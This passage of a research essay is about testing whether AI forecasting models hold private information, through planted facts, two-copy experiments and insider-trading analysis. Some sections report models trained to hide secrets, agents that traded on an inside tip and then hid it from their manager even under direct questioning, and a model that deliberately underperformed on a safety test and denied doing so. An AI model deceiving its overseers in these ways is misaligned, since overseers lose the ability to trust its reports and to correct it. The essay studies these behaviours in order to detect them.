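However, a market dominated by copies of one model could make private information easier to detect, because the price would already reflect most of what that model can infer from public facts. If one copy still kept beating the price, better reasoning would be an unlikely explanation, and an evaluator would have more reason to check whether that copy had private information.

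## Predictions against expert consensus in science and mathematics

Most scientific questions, such as whether a drug will shrink tumors, have no market price. To compare a model with experts, an evaluator has to ask the experts what they expect and then wait for the result. A model can't do well on such a test by copying a price. But nobody profits from correcting the experts, so a mistaken consensus can last for decades.

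People can start checking a model's proof or calculation immediately, and one correct answer may be enough to show that the experts were wrong.

### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team changed the results in each abstract, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing scores 50%.

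The researchers counted as each model's choice the version whose text it predicted better. On 200 questions, 15 models averaged 81.4% correct, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers for which the neuroscientists rated their own expertise highest raised their average to 66.2%. The gap is at least four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Leakage might explain the models' edge over experts on BrainBench, because many papers circulate as public drafts before a journal publishes them. One of the team's checks looked for texts that an ordinary compression program can't shrink much but the model predicts easily, since the model has probably memorized such texts. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But scientific articles known to be in the training data gave much the same results as articles known not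 to be, so the check evidently can't detect a text that a model saw only once or twice.

A better check was to train small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. The largest model scored 72%, only about two standard errors above the human average, but leaked abstracts can't have caused that score.

The abstracts may still hint at the result, because researchers write the opening sentences after they know it and often frame them to lead up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, possibly including this framing.

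### Choosing between research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and gave it a tool for searching earlier work. On 1,585 newer pairs, the system was right 77% of the time.

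Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the researchers describe as no better than guessing. It may have been somewhat better, because they asked each question twice with the ideas in opposite orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Either way, an evaluator who tested only the model without fine-tuning would have missed most of what it could learn to do with a few thousand examples.

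At least one idea in each test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. However, a language model with access to the papers wrote the descriptions of the ideas. It was told to leave out the results, but its wording could still have favored the winners. Accuracy was 63.6% in a test on 35 unpublished ideas, whose experiments other researchers had carried out. This test avoids the risk of leaked papers.

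The comparison with people used only 45 pairs, all about language models. Five researchers judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about 155 pairs.

Questions of this kind are no longer scarce. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. But expert answers are slow to collect. The experts averaged nine minutes per answer, so five opinions on each of 155 pairs would take almost 120 hours of expert time.

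### Forecasting effects in social science

Other researchers have asked models to predict the size of an effect instead of choosing between two outcomes. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters' predictions.

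In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and human experts did about equally well at predicting the results of a single large study of emotions and gender. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89.

A correlation shows whether a forecaster can tell large effects from small ones, but not whether it gets their sizes right. If a model doubled all its forecasts, their correlation with the results would stay the same. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) measures the size of the errors. Models read the plans that economists had registered before their experiments, then forecast the effects in standard deviations of the outcome. Because the plans predate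 the results, they mostly avoid the framing problem in BrainBench, although some contain results from pilot studies.

For GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt used only papers whose results came out from May 2026 onward, after the model's cutoff, and gave it no web search. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The 862 forecasts came from only 21 papers, so they are weaker evidence than 862 independent forecasts would be.

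Vivalt also had the models flag any results they recalled. They flagged none for the papers in the study, but did flag some for papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. This shows the check can catch leaks, though a model may fail to flag a result it recalls. The study compared the models with simple statistical rules, not economists, so it doesn't show an edge over expert opinion.

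In the natural sciences, models' edge over experts is less clear. On *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental outcomes, models scored between 14% and 26% and human experts about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with those on BrainBench, where guessing alone scores 50%, but they show that beating experts on one kind of scientific question doesn't imply beating them on another.

### How strong were the experts?

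The neuroscientists in BrainBench were unpaid volunteers who answered nine questions each. They weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas in their own work they could take time to read related papers before predicting a result. The researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking something up. Neuroscience is also a broad field, so someone who studies memory might have had to judge a paper on spinal repair.

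BrainBench also compared models with individual experts, not with a panel's combined judgment. If each expert were right 63.4% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 74% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven would be right about 82% of the time, matching the models. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so a real panel would gain less from voting.

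Wen and colleagues combined experts' answers, but the combined answers were no more accurate than a coin toss. About two-thirds of the experts had published on the topic they judged. Each was paid a flat $50 for completing a topic, with no bonus for correct answers.

It is doubtful that these experts had a consensus. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward the majority.

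Wen and colleagues also tried to estimate the best human performance by counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, which gave an accuracy of 60%. With nine questions per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%. The experts may therefore have shared a misleading rule of thumb. Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly favored the more mathematically complex idea.

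The fine-tuned system clearly had some skill, because it was right on 77% of a large test set. But beating these experts adds little further evidence of skill. A stronger comparison would be with a panel of specialists who have good forecasting records, like the superforecasters in live tournaments, and who can look things up and earn more for accurate answers.

### Superhuman but not private

A model can beat experts at predicting results by learning the statistical patterns of a literature too large for anyone to read. The small models trained from scratch are good evidence of this, since their training data consisted entirely of published neuroscience. The data contained 1.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 20 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. The models' knowledge is superhuman in breadth, even though each piece of it is public.

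This kind of memory may work very differently from an expert's understanding. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also did very well on BrainBench. In the original study, the difficulty of questions had an average correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and people. The models and the neuroscientists evidently used different clues, so their combined answers could be more accurate than either group's alone.

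*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring such background knowledge by the number of examples from a particular field that an algorithm would need to train on before it predicted as well as the language model. If the number is 500, the model's general training has saved a researcher from collecting 500 examples. An evaluator can use the same comparison to examine a suspicious edge. If an algorithm trained on a modest amount of public data can match the edge, private information isn't needed to explain it.

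### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI. Many were variations on calculations in the experts' recent papers, with new numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

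The model initially seemed to have made several more mistakes. The researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case.

Suppose four of the 50 official answers had been wrong. Without the second look, the model would have scored 45, and its better answers to those four questions would have been marked wrong. Grading against a fixed answer key can't show that a model knows more than the people who wrote the key. Other physics tests have had similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

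In a forecasting test, a disagreement between a model and the experts can't be settled until the outcome is known. Here, people could use the disagreements to choose which calculations to recheck. This method misses errors that the model and the expert share, because nobody rechecks the answers on which they agree. Shared errors are unlikely when the two calculations are independent, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems and might have picked up a model's mistake.

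Because the experts used AI tools, Chandra and colleagues also can't rule out leakage, since an expert who pastes an unpublished calculation into a chatbot gives it to the chatbot's developer. Still, public knowledge probably accounts for most of the model's success. It solved 46 problems without web search, even though many depend on formulas from specialized papers. The researchers infer that leading models have memorized much of the physics literature.

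### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the usual method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, but in November 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it is exactly 9/4. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 32 times as large as n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a faster method exists.

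Experts never had much evidence for their expectation. In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He was skeptical because there was no strong argument for 2, though there was none for a larger value either.

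A correct forecast would have been weak evidence of superhuman knowledge. Suppose experts had given a 10% chance that the exponent was above 2 and a model had given 90%. The model would have assigned the correct answer nine times the probability that the experts did, but a lucky contrarian could have done the same. In the earlier betting example, it took about 150 forecasts, each 10 points from the market price, to reach a factor of 20. The proof settled the question by itself, and no forecast could have been scored without it.

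Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. OpenAI's 111-page paper comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so a person has to check only that the formal statement means what it should. Maier describes this statement as short and readable. It covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent for ordinary numbers.

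People have also worked through part of the result themselves. Showing that the exponent is 9/4 requires a method that is fast enough and a proof that no faster method exists. OpenAI had published the first part in October, and Rafael Pass and others soon proved it in different ways. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

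An OpenAI model also disproved Paul Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, people had widely believed for decades that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but the model constructed arrangements with more of these pairs.

### What to ask a model for

An evaluator should ask for an answer and its justification when people can verify the answer, but needs a scored record of forecasts when only the outcome can settle the question.

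| Question | What settles it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical statement true? | A proof, ideally one that software can check | The proof |
| What does this calculation give? | Redoing the steps in dispute | The number and the working |
| Which of two AI methods works better? | Running both | Forecasts recorded before the runs |
| Will this event happen? | Waiting | A long record of forecasts |

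A valid proof is sufficient evidence for its conclusion, whatever the model's real reasons were. A justification for a forecast is much less useful, because a model can remember the answer and still give sensible reasons for it.

A proof, unlike a forecasting record, needs no correction for the number of attempts. If 500 models attempt a theorem and one proves it, the theorem is still true. The failures matter only for estimating how often such models succeed.

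But a proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. A model could have taken the main step from an unpublished manuscript that someone uploaded, and the proof would be just as valid. To rule that out, an evaluator would still have to find out what the model had access to.

Claims that researchers can test with quick experiments fall between proofs, which need no experiment, and forecasts, which have to wait for events. For example, an evaluator can commission a test of which AI method works better. The number of outcomes then depends on the budget, so collecting 155 might take weeks instead of years. The evaluator can also choose experiments whose results the model and the experts strongly disagree about.

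People can verify an answer only if they have access to it, and developers may have good reasons to withhold it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026. The public then has to rely on the people who were allowed to check.

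## Experiments in which the hidden knowledge is planted

A test for hidden knowledge needs a positive control, which is a case where the test should give a positive result. For example, a laboratory can check a pregnancy test by running it on a sample that contains the hormone. Dominus found no ForecastBench entrant that significantly beat the market, but that result alone doesn't show whether the test would have detected a model with private information. A researcher can check by giving a model a private fact and then running the test on it. A copy of the model without the fact serves as a negative control, which shows how often the test gives a false alarm.

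### Making sure there is a secret to find

A positive control works only if the model has the secret. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. But every run had the same text up to that question, and a language model's state depends only on the text so far, so the runs can't have held different choices. When Shkolnikov instead wrote a choice into the model's context and labelled it secret, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

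Planting a fact by training takes more work. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which a false claim was true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and tested whether it used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, if the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. Most claims planted this way held up when another model argued against them, though claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. Claims that the researchers put in the prompt instead often collapsed under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept such claims more readily, but the models still held them less firmly than claims learned from documents.

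Some of the claims Slocum and colleagues planted were about events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The unmodified model often agreed with these claims, because the researchers had picked surprising real events and claimed the opposite, which had seemed more likely beforehand. Without the unmodified model as a comparison, they would have overestimated the effect of the training.

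### Facts that a model has but doesn't state

A model can also encode a fact that it almost never states, even if no one trained it to hide that fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then compared different ways of scoring the answers by the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

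The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing the answer. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Its output probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly and the best external score ranked 5, while the probe ranked all 8 correctly. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best external method, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

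Newer models store more facts but still can't always retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis played its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

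These facts were public, and the models weren't concealing them. But the same failure could occur with private facts. A model might have learned a confidential launch date in training and still not use it, because a forecasting question looks nothing like the memo that contained the date. The model would then have no edge for a test to detect.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt. The third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies having any information about the user's gender.

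The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones that had the secret in their prompts, while untrained models without it did little or no better than chance. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and used various techniques to try to guess the secret. The most effective was to write the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. With this technique, the auditor found the secret over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. It worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

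Reading the models' internal activity also helped the auditor, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, and its activity may then contain little trace of it. As a negative control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of readings from untrained models. These didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the untrained model could already partly decode.

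Planted secrets can be too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the methods that read internal activity worked unrealistically well. They later added ten times as much unrelated material. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated text or using fewer documents makes the traces of finetuning fainter, but also affects how far the model accepts the planted claim. A method that finds planted secrets may therefore miss a fact that a model picked up from one document among billions.

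Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, instead of planting knowledge themselves. Qwen3 often makes false statements about these topics but sometimes answers correctly, so it must have learned at least some of the facts. On 90 questions about censored topics, the models' answers contained more of the facts when the researchers had them continue plain text instead of a chat, or first showed them examples of truthful answers. No technique eliminated the false answers.

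### An inside tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company. According to Shkolnikov, the model received an inside tip, traded on it and then hid the tip from its manager. A forum post about *Chat Bankman Fried*, a study of whether models would misuse customers' funds, mentions earlier failed attempts to reproduce the insider trading.

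In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The agents received a public recommendation to hold the shares and a private tip that a merger was imminent. No prompt included an instruction to use the tip or to hide it. In 14,000 single-agent runs, which varied the instructions and the degree of pressure, the agent traded on the tip 35.4% of the time. After these trades, it hid the tip in 90.8% of its reports, and in 96.5% of those cases it kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. Teams of three agents traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs.

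A test based only on trades would have missed the tip in nearly 65% of the single-agent runs, because an agent that has a tip and declines to use it makes the same trades as an agent with no tip. Asking the agents wouldn't have helped much either, since about 88% of those that traded on the tip concealed it both in the report and under questioning. These models are well behind the current best ones, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

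The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 the same kind of tip and measured how strongly they preferred to deny having received it. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen than when the manager did. These differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The preference changed even more depending on whether the prompt spelled out the tactic of concealment or gave only a motive for it.

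### The missing test against a price

None of these experiments tested whether a planted fact gives a model an edge over a market price. Two others come closer.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) ran 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three AI traders that had different private information. In the easiest version, a contract pays if sales exceed a million in at least two of three countries, and each trader learns the result for one country. If the first trader has good news, it should push the price to 75%, the chance that sales also exceeded a million in at least one of the other two countries. A second trader with good news can infer the first trader's result from this price and push the price to 100%.

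In the median market, the final price implied a probability of almost 100% for the correct outcome in the two easier versions, 73% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest. Newer models did better in all but the hardest version. Galanis also cites a study of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information. If other markets are similar, someone with private information can often keep an edge over the price. But Galanis didn't test whether an outsider could tell who had the private information, only how much of it reached the price.

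In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a forecasting model that received news articles with each question. They removed articles one at a time, so they knew exactly what information lay behind each forecast. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't change to match. Probes of its internal activity followed the changes much better, and predicted their direction 84% of the time. When the researchers added fabricated articles, the model concealed their influence in only 2.9% of cases. An evaluator could use the same method with confidential documents, but the study compared the model's forecasts with each other and with outcomes, not with market prices.

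A test that compares a model's forecasts with a market price also has to account for copying. A model that has read a confidential memo but repeats the price in its prompt looks like any other competent forecaster. Leaving out the price, as ForecastBench does in half of its paired runs, gives the memo a chance to affect the answer.

A model that isn't shown the market price may do far worse than the market overall even if it has private facts, so the evaluator needs to compare it with a similar model that lacks those facts.

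### A protocol with two copies

A researcher could run the missing test as follows.

1. Collect a true, unpublished fact for each of 400 questions about future events, such as a museum's visitor numbers or a manufacturer's delivery schedule. Pick 100 of the questions at random.
2. Make two copies of a model. Train the informed copy on documents that contain the 100 facts. Train the clean copy on equally many documents about the same subjects, with the facts left out.
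3. Check that the informed copy uses the facts in other tasks and that the clean copy doesn't.
4. Write down the scoring rule, the reasons for excluding a question and the threshold for success. Deposit this plan with someone outside the team.
5. Have both copies forecast all 400 questions at the same time, without showing them the price. Give them the same search tool, block prediction markets and log every search and every page they read.
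6. Record the forecasts before the outcomes exist, along with the market price at that moment.
7. When the events are over, compare the copies' scores on the 100 questions and on the other 300.

Step 1 picks the 100 questions at random so that they are not systematically easier than the rest. The clean copy also needs training, because extra training can itself change how a model forecasts. As a similar control, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with copies trained on randomized labels, using 2,300 questions, and found that the copies forecast worse.

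For step 6, the researcher can use the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers at the forecast deadline, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do. The forecasts should stay secret until the events are over, because otherwise traders could use them and the price would start to reflect the private facts.

The numbers in this table are invented. The first three rows are Brier scores (lower is better), and the rest are differences between them.

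| | 100 questions with planted facts | 300 other questions | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Clean copy | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Informed copy | 0.130 | 0.172 | 0.1615 |
| Clean copy's edge over the price | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Informed copy's edge over the price | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.0185 |
| Informed copy's lead over the clean copy | 0.040 | −0.002 | 0.0085 |

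The informed copy has a raw edge of 0.0185 over the market. The clean copy has an edge of 0.010 without any private information, so more than half of the informed copy's edge comes from other sources. With a standard error of 0.004, the clean copy's edge would be statistically significant, and an evaluator who relied on the raw edge might wrongly conclude that it had inside information.

The difference between the copies isolates the effect of the planted facts. The informed copy leads by 0.040 on the 100 questions the facts concern and trails by 0.002 on the others, perhaps because of a side effect of its training. The facts therefore improved its score on those 100 questions by about 0.042. Both copies face the same market price, so it cancels out, and an outdated price can't produce the difference. Better reasoning cancels out too, because both copies started as the same model.

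Leaked answers should mostly cancel out as well, but the researcher still needs the logs. The informed copy can use a private fact to decide what to search for, and may then find public pages that the clean copy misses. The researcher can measure the effect of those pages by giving them to the clean copy and asking it to forecast again.

If the difference between the copies' scores on a question with a planted fact has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error over 100 questions is 0.015. The improvement of 0.042 is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, even after allowing for uncertainty on the other questions. The test has nearly an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large, by the earlier power formula. With facts planted on only 10 questions, the standard error would be about 0.047, which is larger than the effect. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of facts would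 show how much private information a model can have before the test detects it.

The price is still useful because it shows whether an ordinary market test would have found the planted facts. Suppose the same facts improved a weaker model's score from 0.230 to 0.190 on the 100 questions, while the market scored 0.100. Both copies would score much worse than the market, so a test of the raw edge would miss the planted facts, but comparing the copies would still show the 0.040 difference.

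### When there is no clean copy

An evaluator who suspects a released model of having private information has no copy without that information for comparison. If the information comes from connected documents, the evaluator can disconnect them, but nobody can reliably remove a fact that a model learned in training.

An earlier version of the same model is one substitute. It lacks any private facts the developer has added since, but it also lacks the newer version's general improvements. The evaluator can estimate the effect of those improvements by testing both versions on unrelated topics. Suppose the new version beats the old one by 0.015 on ordinary questions and by 0.045 on questions about its developer's own products. General improvement would explain 0.015 of the larger lead, leaving 0.030 that might come from private information. This assumes the improvements help equally on both kinds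 of questions. The new version has probably also read more recent public news, so the evaluator should give both versions the same up-to-date articles.

Another option is to compare the model with several rivals that receive the same articles and search results. If one model does far better than the rest on a single topic, it may have information that the others lack. The comparison also shows how much models normally differ. If the rivals' scores on the topic are up to 0.03 apart, a lead of 0.03 is unremarkable. But a model could also lead because its developer trained it more heavily on the developer's own public manuals, which would look like inside information. The comparison could also miss hidden knowledge if the rivals' developers bought the same confidential data, because then no model would stand out.

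In the two-copy experiment, the researcher knows which 100 questions the planted facts concern. Someone evaluating a model suspected of having hidden knowledge has to guess which questions that knowledge concerns, and should commit to the guess before seeing any scores.

Comparing a forecasting model with an earlier version or a rival without the private facts may not reveal its hidden knowledge if the model scores below its ability. Models sometimes do this deliberately. Cywiński and colleagues cite a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 did so on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

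A lie detector might catch such a model, but detectors need positive controls too. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests them on 13 models that mention a hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it when asked. The researchers left out another model because it didn't lie consistently enough. They also didn't train any of the models to evade the detectors, so a detector that does well on these models could still fail on one that had learned to evade it. A model that shows no edge may therefore still be hiding knowledge, even if the same test has found every fact that researchers planted in other models.

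## How private information shows in human trading records

Some people trade on real inside information, but nobody labels those traders, whereas a researcher who plants a fact in a model knows which model has it. Much of the evidence comes from Polymarket, which publishes every trade on a blockchain under the trader's wallet address, a kind of account number that doesn't reveal the owner. In 2026 several research groups searched these records for insiders, and US prosecutors charged two traders by name.

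People usually start to suspect private information when a bet is unusually profitable and well timed. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir) describes six new Polymarket wallets that bet on a US strike on Iran in the hours before the attack of February 28, 2026, and made about $1.2 million. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. But Polymarket has over 150,000 users a day, and some of them will make a bet like that by luck.

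### Five signals of an informed bet

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because someone can have inside information about one event and none about the rest. The score combines five signals:

1. The bet is large compared with other people's bets.
2. It is large compared with the same wallet's other bets.
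3. It made a profit.
4. It came shortly before the event.
5. The wallet bet almost entirely on one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market. These had a win rate of 69.9% and made about $143 million.

The 70% figure has to be compared with the prices the traders paid, because someone who buys contracts at 74 cents will win about 74% of the time without any private information. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, give figures from a later version of the study. Of the 197,705 flagged pairs whose outcome was known, 69.9% made a profit and 75.03% held the winning side. Based on the prices paid, 74.35% would have been expected to hold the winning side anyway, so the excess was only 0.69 percentage points.

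This average combines two groups with very different results. Pairs with scores of 200 or more made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the rest made $52.8 million less. We would expect this if a minority of the flagged traders were well informed. However, profit is one of the five signals in the score, so winning a bet also raises its score. A cleaner test would rank the bets by the other four signals and check whether the top ones won more often than their prices implied.

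Mitts and Ofir first called the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound", but have since disclaimed that reading and describe the flagged pairs as a deliberately broad pool of candidates. OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) still presented the figure as money earned by bettors with insider information. In the same article, Mitts said the trader in the headline "could have possessed the information without being an insider".

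### Telling skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied whole accounts instead of single bets, using data on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Their sign-randomization test, explained in Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), checks whether an account chose the right side more often than expected by chance.

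The researchers added up an account's actual profit. They then kept its events, bet sizes, prices and timing the same, but randomly switched the direction of its trades, so that some purchases became sales. All trades on one event switched together, because someone who buys "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" is making the same bet twice. They repeated this 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real account, they classed its owner as a skilled winner.

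Suppose an account bet on five events and made money on all of them. If both directions are equally likely for each bet, only one in 32 random versions does as well, so the account passes. A second account made $1,000 on one event and lost $50 on each of four others, for a total profit of $800. Half of its random versions keep the $1,000 win and therefore do at least as well, so the test classifies this profit as luck. An account that bet on only one event can never pass, because at least half of its random versions do as well.

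By this test, 3.14% of accounts belonged to skilled winners. Another 29% made money but could have been lucky. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that only about 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, so a list of the biggest winners would consist mostly of lucky people.

A 5% threshold can pass up to 5% of unskilled accounts, so the 3.14% is not by itself evidence of skill. Persistence is better evidence. When the researchers classified accounts using some events and retested them on others, 44% of the skilled winners passed again. Luck alone would give about 5%, and the equivalent figure for mutual fund managers is roughly 10%.

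Some of that persistence could come from betting habits. If someone with no edge buys ten contracts at 90 cents, each with a 90% chance of paying out, there is a 35% chance that all ten pay. If the random versions give each direction an equal chance, only one in 1,024 would match that record, and the buyer would be classed as skilled. People who like to bet on favorites will probably do so again, and some will pass the test both times. But the skilled winners' trades also predicted later price changes, which a preference for favorites doesn't easily explain.

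### Accounts that trade only once

The test for skill can't detect a person who opens an account, trades on one secret and then stops. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to flag possible insiders. It covered accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event and stopped when it was over, with at least $1,000 in trades and $1,000 in profit. In the April 2026 version of their paper, 1,950 accounts met these conditions, with a median profit of $2,758.

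In one notable success, the rule flagged three accounts that had bet on the removal of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured on January 3, 2026. The most profitable of the three made $409,882. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant involved in planning the operation, with using classified information to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. Nechepurenko notes the match but does not say the account was Van Dyke's, because nobody has published a link between the two. The charge is also still an allegation.

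The skill test had classed all three accounts as lucky winners. A betting test would also have missed the largest account, which traded $33,933 worth of contracts and ended with about 13 times its stake. If prices are fair, a bettor has up to a 1-in-13 chance of doing that, which is too high to pass an ordinary 5% test, even before accounting for the other bettors. The account looks suspicious because of when it opened, what it bet on and when it stopped.

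Skill and inside information leave different trading records. According to Macey and Enriques, the skilled accounts traded in 78 markets on average and made their money from faster or better analysis, or from spotting inconsistent prices. A typical insider has a single piece of private information and makes a few large bets on it shortly before it becomes public.

This contrast may not carry over to AI systems. People have private information on few subjects because they have few jobs, but an assistant connected to thousands of companies' files could have it on many subjects at once, and its record would look like steady skill. Most of the insider signals also have no equivalent in a forecasting test, where a model doesn't open an account or choose how much to stake. The closest equivalent to a large, sudden bet is when a model that normally stays close to the market price makes a forecast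 far from it on one question.

### Longshots that win too often

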